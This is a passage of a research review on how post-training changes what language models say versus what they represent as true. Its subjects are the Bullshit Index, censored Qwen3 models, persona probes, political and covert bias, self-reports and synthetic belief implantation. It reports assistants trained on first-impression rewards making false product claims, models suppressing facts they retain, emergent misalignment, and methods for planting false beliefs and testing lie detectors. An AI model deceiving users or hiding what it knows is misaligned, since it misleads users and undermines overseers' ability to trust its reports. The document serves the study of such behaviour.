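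To find out whether the assistant still had the facts right, the researchers also asked it directly whether the product had the feature and took the probability of "yes" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index measures how little the claims depend on these beliefs. The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for speech that is indifferent to truth. The formula is

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ · √(q(1 − q)).

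μ₁ is the average belief for features the assistant claimed were present, and μ₀ is the average for features it claimed were absent. σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of positive claims. An index of 0 means the claims closely follow the beliefs or systematically reverse them, and an index of 1 means the two are unrelated. After training, the index rose by 0.285, with a 95 percent interval from 0.216 to 0.355.

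The index is also affected by a general tendency to say yes, which is a weakness for an audit. Suppose an assistant gives four products probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of having a feature. If it claims the feature for the products at 0.9 and 0.8, the index is 0.01. If it also claims the feature for the product at 0.2, the index rises to 0.35, although it still claims the feature only for the products it considers most likely to have it. Part of the measured rise could therefore come from a lower threshold for saying yes.

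Sensitivity and the criterion can separate the two effects. Both can be calculated from the rates for present and absent features. In Llama 3 8B, the criterion moved from 0.02 to −1.24, a strong lean towards claiming that the feature is there, and sensitivity fell from 2.3 to 1.5. So the assistant became much more inclined to say yes, and its claims became less closely tied to the facts in its prompt.

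The measure of belief has limits too. It is a second answer from the same model, not a reading of its internal states. It also allowed only "yes" or "no", although a claim could also be "uncertain". When a feature was unspecified, the assistant couldn't give the correct answer, which was that it didn't know.

All the relevant facts were in the prompt, so the assistant only had to read them. This helps the auditor, who knows exactly what information the model had. The experiment is good evidence that training changed what the model reports, but it provides hardly any evidence about what training did to the beliefs stored in the weights.

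It is also unclear whether the earlier model in the comparison had only been through pretraining. *Machine Bullshit* calls it a "base LLM" and names it only as Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B. But in the sample conversations it greets customers, offers to help and answers the question, so it had probably already been through instruction tuning. If so, the results show the effect of a late stage of post-training, and an auditor can't use them to compare a pretrained model with an assistant.

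The training itself is better documented. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a larger model play a customer and choose between conversations with two shops, then trained the assistants on 10,000 of these choices. In another condition, the simulated customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before choosing between the conversations. Assistants trained on these choices were more truthful, and in a study with 200 people, their buyers regretted 23 percent of their decisions, compared with 64 percent for the first group of assistants. Rewarding a good first impression therefore seems to cause the false claims, since training on sales conversations is not enough to explain them.

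The effect also appeared outside the shop. Liang and colleagues found that accuracy on a test of recognizing invented answers fell from 57 to 50 percent after training on first impressions, but was 58 percent after training on outcomes. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the assistant had become worse at recognizing invented answers or had only begun to favor one verdict.

### Topics that a model has learned to suppress

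The shop assistants contradicted facts in their prompts, but other models contradict facts they learned in training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies two Qwen3 models, which often refuse to discuss topics that are politically sensitive in China or make false statements about them. These topics include the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

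The researchers had another model write 960 questions on 12 such topics, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 of them for the main tests. For the answer key, they collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1 mini, which answers such questions without censorship, and had a third model check them. They then sampled ten answers to each question from each Qwen3 model.

Many answers were false or evasive, but some were truthful. When asked about Uyghurs, for example, Qwen3 usually made false statements but occasionally gave details that matched the answer key. A model is very unlikely to guess such details, so it must have kept the information. An auditor who took one answer per question could easily have missed the truthful ones and concluded that the model had never learned the facts or had lost them.

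Next, the researchers compared ways of bringing out more of the facts. One of the best was plain completion, where the model continues an ordinary text without the chat template. Putting examples of truthful answers in the prompt also worked well, as did fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects. In the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, ten ordinary answers to a question together contained 26 percent of the facts, and fine-tuning raised this to 73 percent. The training data had nothing to do with the censored topics, so the additional facts must have been in the model already. Plain completion and examples also made three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, more truthful.

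The plain text removed the chat template and also introduced an unbiased speaker, who then gave the suppressed fact. The improvement could come from the missing template, the new speaker or both. The simplest explanation is that the chat format changed what the model reports, but an auditor can separate the two effects by testing all four combinations of template and speaker.

Even filling the prompt with earlier, unrelated conversations made the answers more honest, which suggests that the suppression works best in the short chats that developers usually train for. A test for retained knowledge should therefore include long and unusual contexts as well as short ones.

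Casademunt and colleagues changed the models' role from author to judge. They showed the models their own censored answers as if another model had written them and asked whether the answers were accurate. The models judged accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. When the researchers asked the smaller of the tested models whether its own last answer had been inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

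The model's judgment that an answer is inaccurate is stronger evidence of a reporting change than the occasional correct answers, because it requires the model to favor one account of the facts over another. The correct answers show that the information is available, but a model trained on both official and independent accounts could reproduce either one without treating it as more likely.

Casademunt and colleagues ran their main experiments only on post-trained models. They could show that the models encode more information than their usual answers contain, but not which stage of training caused the suppression. Some of it may come from pretraining, since the pretraining data can include censored text. The obvious next step for an audit would be to test the pretrained versions on the same 90 questions, rewritten as documents.

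### Playing Darwin

In the censored models, changing the speaker brought out information they already had. A persona could also make a model treat false claims as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested this with 15 personas: ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five typical people of their time, such as a 1930s radio engineer.

For each persona, the researchers collected two kinds of false statement. Era-believed statements are ones the person would probably have accepted, like the claim that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. Era-false statements are on similar topics, but the person would have rejected them. If the model only plays a part, a truth probe should give both kinds low scores. If the model adopts the persona's view of the world, the scores of era-believed statements should move towards those of true statements.

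The researchers induced the personas in four ways and measured how the probe scores changed in Llama 3.3 70B. The gap in the last column is the change for era-believed statements minus the change for era-false ones, in the probe's raw units:

| Method | What the researchers did | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Described the character, the era and the limits of the character's knowledge | +0.86 |
| Examples | Put 32 questions and answers about the person's life in the prompt, without the name | +0.46 |
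| Fine-tuning | Trained the model on 300 answers in character | +0.93 |
| Character training | Used preference optimization based on a written description of the character, then fine-tuned on self-descriptions | +0.56 |

The gap was positive with every method, so playing a persona affected how the model represented the statements. But era-believed statements still scored close to era-false ones, so the gap doesn't show that the model came to treat the persona's beliefs as true. The fine-tuned models also had the character's description in their prompt during the test. Since the description alone produced a gap of 0.86, fine-tuning seems to have added very little.

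Calibrated scores, on which false control statements average 0 and true ones average 1, show the same thing. Fine-tuning raised the score of era-believed statements by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. The starting score was already far above that of ordinary falsehoods, which suggests that the probe also reacts to how plausible a statement sounds. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86.

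Failure to take on the role can't explain the small change. The model gave the character's identity in every test with the prompt and 98 percent of the time with fine-tuning. With the examples, it did so only about 50 percent of the time, which may partly explain their smaller gap.

Character training moved era-believed statements 0.20 further towards true on the calibrated scale than era-false ones, while ordinary fine-tuning showed no such effect (−0.03). The character-trained model also denied modern facts that the persona could not have known 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

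The largest shift came from a model that hadn't been asked to play a character. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model harmful in unrelated areas too. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on bad medical advice, and 6 percent of its answers to open-ended questions were then harmful. False statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible moved 0.28 towards true, although the training data were about medicine. Neutral false statements hardly moved. A persona trained with the same recipe and the same amount of data produced a smaller shift, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference.

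The models' answers were a poor guide to these differences. A model fine-tuned to be Darwin spoke convincingly as Darwin, but when the researchers challenged a false claim it had just made, it stood by the claim only 14 percent of the time. The misaligned model stood by its false claims 56 percent of the time and the model with character training 62 percent, even though character training had moved the probe scores less. Using only the probe or only the challenges would have missed some of these differences.

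*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* uses "base model" to mean the developer's ordinary instruction-tuned model before the researchers added a persona. Its experiments therefore compare an assistant playing Darwin with the same assistant without a persona. They show that a post-trained model can take on another character while what it represents as true stays mostly the same. They don't show that a pretrained model would do the same. A pretrained model has no default character, so it might follow the writer of a text more closely.

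### When the framing changes the evidence or the question

When a model changes its answer in a new framing, its belief may have changed too, because the framing can supply evidence. For example, a prompt that introduces a geographer who has just returned from Bokaro gives the model a reason to trust what the geographer writes about the city. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* cites an argument by Smith and colleagues that prompts can change a model's beliefs, so a model that contradicts itself between two contexts may not be lying in either.

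The supposed writer also affects how reliable the answer should be. A simple model makes this effect visible. Let b be the probability that the model would give to "India" if it wrote as someone who is always right, and k the share of such questions that the writer in the prompt gets right. With only two possible answers, the probability of "India" is

P = b · k + (1 − b) · (1 − k).

Suppose b is 0.95 in both versions. If the base model continues the quiz sheet of a pupil who gets 70 percent of answers right, P is 0.68. If the post-trained model answers as an assistant that is right 99 percent of the time, P is 0.94. P has risen by 26 percentage points even though b is the same.

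An auditor can estimate k from control statements that both versions represent correctly, then solve for b:

b = (P − 1 + k) / (2k − 1).

With P = 0.68 and k = 0.7, this gives 0.95 again. The correction is unreliable when k is close to 0.5, because the writer's answers then reveal almost nothing. It also assumes the writer is equally likely to get any statement wrong, but real people share particular mistakes, such as the one about chameleons. The controls for a popular misconception should therefore be other popular misconceptions.

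A framing can also change the question. When a model writes the first page of a novel, it has to place Bokaro within the story, where its location may differ from the real one. If the prompt sets the date to 1882, a question about the tallest building has a different correct answer. Advice depends on consequences as well as beliefs, so a model that assigns a 95 percent probability to a medicine being safe may still tell a user to ask a doctor first without contradicting that estimate. An auditor should expect agreement only between framings that ask about the same fact as of the same date, and should treat advice as evidence of belief only where the best advice depends mainly on whether the claim is true.

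### Does the base model show the real belief?

Much of what the censored models suppress comes out when they stop answering as an assistant. This lends some support to the idea that the base model's answer is the real belief and that post-training only hides it behind an assistant persona. If the base versions of these models state the same facts freely in ordinary documents, comparing the two versions would be a good way to find what post-training suppressed.

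Every prompt suggests some writer, and a neutral atlas entry suggests a careful one. If the persona selection model is right, the base model's answer in an atlas entry and the assistant's answer in a chat both come from characters. Neither character would then be the real one just because it came first or because people see it more often.

The base model can also be wrong where the assistant is right. It may lack a fact that the assistant learned in post-training, or fail to use one it has, as with the negated sentences. An auditor who treated the base model's answers as the standard would count every such correction as a distortion.

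The base model is more useful as a record of how the answers varied before post-training. Suppose it gives one answer in atlas entries, letters and forecasts, and the post-trained model gives the same answer there but a different one in the assistant's role. The auditor can then report that the assistant's answer differs from what the model otherwise treats as true, whichever answer is correct. If the new answer has also spread to those other formats, the evidence favors belief drift, even if the older answer was more accurate. In that case, the auditor should also check the internal states, because emergent misalignment shows that a change in one narrow area can spread to how a model represents the truth of very different claims.

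This comparison only works if the post-trained model stops answering as the assistant. After heavy post-training, a model may continue a letter, a novel and a quiz sheet all in the assistant's voice. Every framing then gives the assistant's answer, and a change in what the model says looks like belief drift. The pupil's quiz can test for this. If the text says that the pupil thinks Paris is in Spain and the post-trained model still fills in "France", the model is not following the character, and its agreement across framings is no longer good evidence of a belief.

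## Contested claims, where there is no answer key

An auditor can check where Bokaro is in an atlas, but has no comparable source for whether a government should raise the minimum wage, whether a military strike was justified, or whether a language model has feelings. The auditor can't label such claims true or false, and so can't compute a model's sensitivity to their truth or count a changed answer as a gain or a loss.

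A base model's answer to a contested question largely reflects what people have written about it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the stances in OLMo 3's training data with the model's own stances on policy issues and found a correlation of 0.91 for the base model. Because a view can be common in the training data without being correct, auditors can't use the base model's answers as an answer key.

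The auditor can still measure how far an answer moved between versions, whether it moved the same way in every framing, and whether distinctions inside the base model survive post-training. The auditor can also use d' to measure how well a model tells Republican from Democratic writing, although this is knowledge about the parties and doesn't show which of them is right.

### Measuring movement

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven base models and their chat versions short stories about conflicts between two countries. In one story, a country shoots down the other's military aircraft for entering its airspace. The model had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which had acted less justifiably. The two questions help distinguish a model that favors China, which should reverse its choice, from one that only prefers a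 particular answer letter. Bladon and Bent also swapped the countries' order and roles, and based their main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answers usually reversed.

The odds in favor of China rose from roughly even in the Qwen 2.5 base model (log-odds −0.15) to about 18 to 1 in its chat version (log-odds +2.91). Six of the seven model families shifted in the direction one would expect from the developer's country, but only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China. With so few families, six out of seven could be chance (p = .125), though a test that also counts the size of the shifts gives p = .032.

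Only the chat versions received their chat templates and a sentence urging them to choose. The Mistral base model put only 0.04 percent of its probability on the two answer letters, so its score means very little. Bladon and Bent concede that the base models may have preferences that these questions don't bring out. Their conclusion that geopolitical bias originates in post-training doesn't extend to every topic. On policy issues, the OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as its post-trained versions, although base models answered less consistently.

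The sign of a score can also depend on the test language. The chat version of Mistral, a French model, scored −1.46 on favoring France when tested in English and +0.45 when tested in French. An auditor who used only one language would have missed this change. The English score is much less reliable, because the model put only 9 percent of its probability on the answer letters in English, compared with 60 percent in French.

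### Splitting a contested sentence

Whether a country acted justifiably depends on both facts and values. A model can change its answer because it expects different consequences or because it weighs the same consequences differently, and only a changed expectation is belief drift in the sense used so far. The psychologist Milton Rokeach called beliefs about how things are descriptive, and beliefs about what people should do or aim for prescriptive. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset for training models on human values, uses his distinction to sort survey questions. An auditor can apply it within a single sentence, such as "The minimum wage should not rise to $15, because that would cost jobs":

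1. List every effect that the sentence asserts or assumes. Here, it is that low-paid workers would lose jobs.
2. Ask whether people with opposite politics could agree on a study that would settle the matter. If so, the part is descriptive. Add a place, a group and a date: "If the United States raised its minimum wage to $15, fewer low-paid workers would have jobs five years later."
3. Write the rest as a value judgment with the facts fixed: "Suppose the increase raised pay for ten million workers and cost half a million jobs. The increase would be right."
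4. Write an opposite version of each statement, to detect a general lean towards "True".
5. Have two people label the statements as descriptive or value judgments independently, and drop those on which they disagree.
6. Put the remaining statements to both versions of the model separately, in several framings.

It is hard to label questions as requests for information or requests for an opinion. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) reports that when people and models confuse the two, they almost always mistake a request for an opinion, such as whether it is ethical to deport illegal immigrants to Rwanda, for a factual question. The study counts predictions, such as how the war in Ukraine will end, as opinions. In an audit they belong with the descriptive statements, because events will eventually settle them.

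The descriptive part of a contested claim may have an answer key once it is separated out. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) started from 10,490 published findings on the direction of economic effects. For 1,056 of them, pro-market and pro-government views predict different results. On a pro-market view, for example, a higher minimum wage should reduce hiring, while on a pro-government view employment should hold up. Across 20 models, accuracy averaged 70.3 percent when the finding matched the pro-government prediction and 59.8 percent when it matched the pro-market one. The gap was still 9.5 points among findings of similar difficulty.

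An auditor could ask both versions of a model about such findings and compare their accuracy gaps. Lee and colleagues did not test base models, so their results don't show whether post-training caused the slant. Each answer in their key records what one study found in one setting, so the question has to describe that setting.

### What a neutral answer can hide

Many post-trained models decline to recommend a policy and list arguments for and against it. Such an answer is compatible with very different expectations about the policy's effects. The invented values below are log-odds of "True", corrected for scale:

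| Statement | Base | Post-trained, hedge only | Post-trained, hidden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minimum wage should rise to $15 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| An increase with the stated effects would be right | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fewer low-paid workers would have jobs | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

Both post-trained models look equally neutral on the first two statements. The first model still predicts job losses, as the base model did, so post-training has changed only how readily it takes a side. The second now predicts no losses, so someone who asks it about employment will get a different picture of the policy, even though it never recommends anything.

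The model may hedge on the descriptive statement too, for example by replying that economists disagree. In that case, log-odds near zero don't mean that it assigns job losses a 50 percent probability, and the sum of the two answer probabilities will usually be low. The auditor can then ask for a number or a forecast. The auditor can also collect a few hundred balanced answers and record which effects and figures they mention. If the estimated job losses in these answers shrink after post-training, the content has changed in a way that the balance between "for" and "against" doesn't show.

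### Partisan features in Llama 3.1 8B

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examined the internals of a model that gives such balanced answers. It builds on *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), which used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find partisan structure in the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe at layer 18 of 32 separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.935.

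Tam then trained a sparse autoencoder, a smaller network that rebuilds each internal state from a few features, here 64 out of 32,768. It resembles a crosscoder but describes one model at a time. Tam took the features that best predicted party, read the 30 tweets that activated each most strongly, and identified five features with recognizable political content. One responded to attacks on the Biden administration, and all 30 of its tweets were Republican. Another responded to progressive advocacy, and all 30 of its tweets were Democratic.

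*The Neutral Mask* gave both versions of the model 84 openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be". The base model continued this one with "a right, not a privilege", while the post-trained model called abortion access a complex and sensitive topic and summarized the arguments. The models' internal states also differed, with scores along the probe's direction ranging from −0.50 to 1.25 in the base model and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the post-trained model. The five political features were active on some prompts in the base model and on none in the post-trained model.

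Tam also added one feature at a time to the states at layer 18 while the models wrote. The base model called the government's diversity programs "a joke" with the anti-Biden feature and a moral imperative with the progressive feature. The post-trained model gave a balanced description both times. Tam concludes that alignment training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the output.

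There is good evidence that the structure survives, because Tam found the direction and the features in the post-trained model itself. They are inactive on the 84 prompts but become active when the model reads partisan tweets. It is less clear that post-training preserved a direction from the base model, because Tam trained no probe on that model and cautions that the base model's scores may not have a partisan meaning.

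The claim that post-training cut the connection is too strong. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, pushing the post-trained model along the whole partisan direction did reverse its stance. It described Medicare for All as "more equitable" when pushed one way and as "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed the other. The single features were also a weaker test, because adding the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score only about an eighth as far as adding the whole direction at equal strength (1.46 against 12.00). The same single-feature additions did change the base model's text, so post-training seems to have made the output harder to influence in this way without disconnecting it.

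The prompt format may explain part of the difference. Tam doesn't state whether the post-trained model received its chat template, or at which token the states were recorded. A template ends every prompt with the same marker, and states recorded at that marker would probably resemble each other and activate fewer distinct features, regardless of how post-training changed the model's politics. The outputs suggest that the format varied, since the post-trained model continued "Medicare for All would" mid-sentence in *The Amplifying Mirror* but started a new answer in *The Neutral Mask*. Running the post-trained model on the 84 openings as raw text would show how much of the narrowing remains without a template.

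A feature that perfectly identified partisan text would still not be a partisan belief, since a political scientist can recognize a Republican tweet without agreeing with it. The base model wrote in the Heritage Foundation's voice when the prompt named that conservative think tank, and in the first person plural when the prompt named the ACLU, a civil liberties group. Pushing the post-trained model along the partisan direction also made it invent quotations from real politicians. These results are consistent with a direction that influences whose voice the model writes in. To show that the direction carries a belief, an auditor would have to find that it also affects descriptive estimates, such as the number of jobs lost, when the prompt suggests no partisan speaker. The results come from a single model with 8 billion weights, and other developers' training may work differently.

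### Overt and covert bias

A political prompt makes its topic obvious, so a model can apply whatever caution it has learned. Sociolinguists faced a similar problem with people who hide their prejudices, and addressed it with the matched-guise test, in which listeners hear the same message in two accents and rate the speakers. Since the content is the same, a difference in the ratings reflects attitudes towards the speakers' groups.

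Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, used a version for language models that Hofmann and colleagues had developed. The model reads a message in African American English or Standard American English, followed by "He is", and the researchers compare the probabilities of a trait t:

q(t) = average of log [P(t | African American English) / P(t | Standard American English)]

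If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2 percent after a prompt in one dialect and 0.1 percent after a prompt in the other, q is ln 2, or about 0.69. This measures covert bias. The same formula measures overt bias when the prompts name the group directly, with words such as "Black" and "White".

Barnhart and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on preferences for helpful and harmless answers, using direct preference optimization and two related methods, ORPO and RLOO. The table shows the average change in q over all personality traits after direct preference optimization:

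| Training | Covert, same message in both dialects | Covert, unrelated messages | Overt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | +0.175 | −0.026 | −0.365 |
| Supervised fine-tuning first | +0.053 | +0.044 | −0.032 |

These averages include both favorable and unfavorable traits, so +0.175 doesn't mean that the model became more hostile to speakers of African American English. Before training, the model linked very favorable and very unfavorable traits to African American English and neutral ones to Standard American English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much, while the overt associations changed more easily. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand made the associations harder to change. The 2024 workshop version of *Aligning to What?* described the result more negatively, reporting that training mostly worsened both kinds of bias or left them about the same.

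The experiment was limited because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights and most of the preference data was unrelated to dialect. Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3 came closer to removing the covert pattern, but it linked most traits to Standard American English instead.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a newer comparison, found a sharper split between explicit and implicit bias in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. In the explicit test, the models rated statements linking "black" or "white" to negative words, guilt or weapons. The share of answers biased against "black" fell from 49.6 to 8.1 percent after post-training. In the implicit test, the models matched "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", and the share rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent.

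The words "black" and "white" can also mean colors, so an auditor could be wrong to conclude that post-training hid a prejudice while strengthening it. When the test used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the post-trained model's implicit score was only 38.5 percent. Activation patching in the 8-billion-weight version showed that post-training had made the model more likely to represent the two words as colors in the implicit test. When Sun and colleagues inserted states from a prompt that was clearly about race, the implicit score fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. The model seems to avoid biased answers mainly when it represents the topic as race, which suggests that post-training changed how it encodes the question more than its beliefs about people.

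*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews similar findings that post-training often lowers explicit bias while implicit bias may persist. But it also cites instruction-tuned models that favored female and Black job applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities, and these effects were much weaker in base models. A difference between overt and covert results is therefore a reason to check whether post-training changed what the model says rather than what it believes, but it doesn't show that the covert answer is the older or truer one.

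### When the claim is about the model itself

Consciousness is the hardest case because there is no accepted test for checking a model's answer, and the model is reporting on itself. When asked "Are you conscious?", a base model may answer "yes" because it is continuing the text as an interview with a person, while a post-trained model may answer "no" because it is repeating a sentence from its training examples.

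Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, provides the most detailed comparison that begins with a true pretrained model. The study covers OLMo 2 1B at each stage of training, with ten questions about inner life in five framings and 25 continuations of each. The values are percentages of continuations:

| | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
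| Claims an inner life, plain question | 30.0 | 25.2 | 12.4 | 8.0 |
| Denies it, plain question | 41.2 | 44.0 | 61.2 | 58.8 |
| Denies it, after a prompt stating that it has none | 53.6 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |

The denials come from the fine-tuning data, where the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs about 2,660 times per billion tokens, compared with 0.28 times per billion in a close stand-in for the pretraining text. The pretrained model rarely spoke as an AI, and 74 percent of the cases where it did came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot. In its other answers, "I" usually referred to an imagined person, so a "yes" was not a claim about the model.

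The final model's denial of an inner life depends on the assistant role. Without the chat template, it claimed an inner life in 32.4 percent of its answers to the plain question, about as often as the base model. With the template, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25 answers when told to ignore its guidelines. When Šekrst asked it to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day. This is good evidence that the model's reports changed, but not evidence of an underlying belief. The model is very small, and larger ones may behave differently.

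*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) covers more models, giving a 48-item questionnaire to 67 pairs of base and post-trained versions. Agreement with warm self-descriptions, such as finding joy in little things, rose in 62 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement with statements about distress or loss of control rose by only 0.04 on average, with large shifts in both directions. Post-training therefore doesn't simply teach models to deny an inner life. But the base models could answer only with a number on the scale, while the post-trained models answered freely in their chat templates, so the format may explain part of the difference.

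A single post-trained model's answers to such questions can also change completely with the prompt. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), GPT-4o reported subjective experience in all 50 trials after a prompt that directed its attention to its own processing, and in none under three control conditions.

Šekrst proposes three requirements for a self-report to count as evidence about a model's internal states. First, the report should stay the same across framings, including ones that presuppose the opposite answer. Second, its "I" should refer to the model in every framing. Third, if training installed the wording, researchers should be able to change the report by changing an internal state while keeping the prompt fixed. They must identify that state without relying on the reports, because otherwise they may only be steering the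 tendency to say "yes". Šekrst cites an experiment in which Lindsey sometimes changed the report by inserting known concepts into the internal states of Anthropic's Opus models. The models reported the inserted concepts about 20 percent of the time under favorable conditions.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tried this with a direction associated with pain. The added state changed the models' behavior, and a probe could still decode it where the answer forms. Training could also teach a model to name the state without error, but without that training, the models almost never reported it more often than in matched controls. The one exception was an excess of 2.2 percentage points. A model can therefore answer "no" while the internal state it is being asked about is present, although the experiment does not show that the model feels this state as pain.

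## Testing the audit on known changes and reaching a verdict

An auditor who finds belief drift in a released model can't look up whether the finding is right. But they can first test the audit on known-change models, which they train or prompt so that they know the correct verdict in advance. Developers of a drug test similarly try it on blood samples they prepared, some with the drug and some without, before using it on patients.

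### Three models with a known answer

| Known-change model | How to build it | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Altered belief | Train the model on many documents that treat a false claim as true | Belief drift |
| Changed speech | Instruct the model to answer as if the claim were true | Reporting change |
| Unrelated training | Train the model on the same amount of text about something else | No drift |

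Counting every changed answer as drift would give the right verdict for the model with an altered belief and the model with unrelated training, but the wrong one for the model where only speech changed. Counting every shift in internal states as drift would probably also give the wrong verdict for the model with unrelated training, because any training shifts those states somewhat.

The changed-speech model is only useful if the auditor knows what the model believed before the instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) checks this by sampling five answers to each question from the model in its ordinary assistant role and discarding questions on which the model disagreed with the established facts. If the model contradicts one of the remaining facts when told to, the auditor can attribute the contradiction to the instruction.

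The usual way to alter a belief is synthetic document fine-tuning. Another language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook pages and papers as if the claim were true, and the auditor trains the model on them as in pretraining. The model may still not adopt the belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether the training worked takes essentially the same methods as checking any other belief, so there is a risk of circularity. An auditor can reduce this risk by confirming the implanted belief with different methods from the ones being tested. If debates and practical tasks confirm the belief, the auditor can use that model to test the probes, but not the debates.

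Document training also has side effects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and found that training on documents about a single false fact made models worse at telling the two apart. If the unrelated text were ordinary web pages, an auditor might mistake this side effect for the altered belief. The unrelated text should therefore also be synthetic documents, written in the same way about a different subject.

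### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Suppose an auditor builds 24 models of each kind, each with a different claim, and runs the whole audit on them without knowing which is which. These are invented results:

| Known-change model | Tested | Verdict "belief drift" | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered belief | 24 | 18 | 75% (detection rate) |
| Changed speech | 24 | 3 | 12.5% (false alarms) |
| Unrelated training | 24 | 1 | 4.2% (false alarms) |

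The two false-alarm rates should stay separate because their effect depends on how common each kind of claim is. Suppose post-training changed the model's belief in 80 of 1,000 claims, changed only its reports on 200, and left 720 alone. The auditor would expect to correctly flag 60 of the 80 belief changes, and to wrongly flag 25 of the 200 reporting changes and 30 of the 720 unchanged claims. Only 60 of the 115 drift verdicts, or 52 percent, would be right, even though the false-alarm rates look low.

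The rates are also uncertain. With 18 detections in 24 models, the 95 percent interval for the detection rate runs from about 55 to 88 percent. Even with no false alarms in 24 models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 12 percent.

The detection rate also depends on the size of the implanted change. When researchers varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000, the false belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. An auditor can train a series of models on increasing numbers of documents and report the smallest number at which the method reliably finds the change.

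### Twenty-four false facts

That experiment comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, the most thorough study of whether implanted facts become beliefs. They wrote 24 false facts of four degrees of plausibility:

| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the end of the training data | 5 | An uprising against the Assad government in Syria failed in December 2024 |
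| Event before the end of the training data | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious error | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance |

For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it was true, with supporting details and consequences. They then used three methods to implant the fact in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct weight editing, they split those paragraphs into single claims and used AlphaEdit, which overwrites the link between a subject and what the model associates with it. For document training, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed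 with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Three tests measured generality, meaning whether the model uses the false fact when the prompt doesn't mention it. One of the egregious facts was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven (a practical task), describe a commercial bakery's safety rules (a consequence), and roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget (which depends on how fast ovens wear out). Another model judged whether each answer fit the false fact or the true one.

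Prompting and document training did well on these tests, except that the egregious facts seldom carried over to practical tasks. Weight editing did poorly throughout and often changed only one aspect of the fact. For events after the end of the training data, even the unmodified model often gave answers that fitted the false version, because the real events had been surprising. A high score on these events is therefore weak evidence of a changed belief unless it is compared with the unmodified model's score.

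Three robustness tests challenged the belief. In one, a system prompt told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer according to what it really believed. In another, the model had to find the error in a text that asserted the false fact. In the third, a second model argued against the false fact over four turns of conversation.

Prompted beliefs often failed the tests. When told to say what it really believed, the prompted model correctly answered that Kansas voters had rejected the amendment. The document-trained model still answered that it had passed by 52 to 48 percent, and in the debate it attributed the narrow result to high turnout in rural counties. Most document-trained beliefs passed all three tests, but the egregious ones were weaker. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when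 asked to criticize a text.

Longer reasoning didn't help the models recover the truth. The researchers implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 percent of cases.

Challenging an implanted belief is informative only if the model would resist the same kind of challenge to its true beliefs. When a simulated web search returned a detailed text contradicting the implanted fact, document-trained models often gave up the fact. But for most kinds of fact, a search result supporting the falsehood swayed the unmodified model about as easily. An auditor should therefore challenge true control beliefs in the same way and compare the results.

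### Why a flipped probe does not prove drift

Slocum and colleagues also trained ordinary truth probes on 200 true and false statements about which category a company, plant or artist belongs to, then applied the probes to answers that matched the false fact and answers that matched the true one. For most facts, document training flipped the result, so the probes classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

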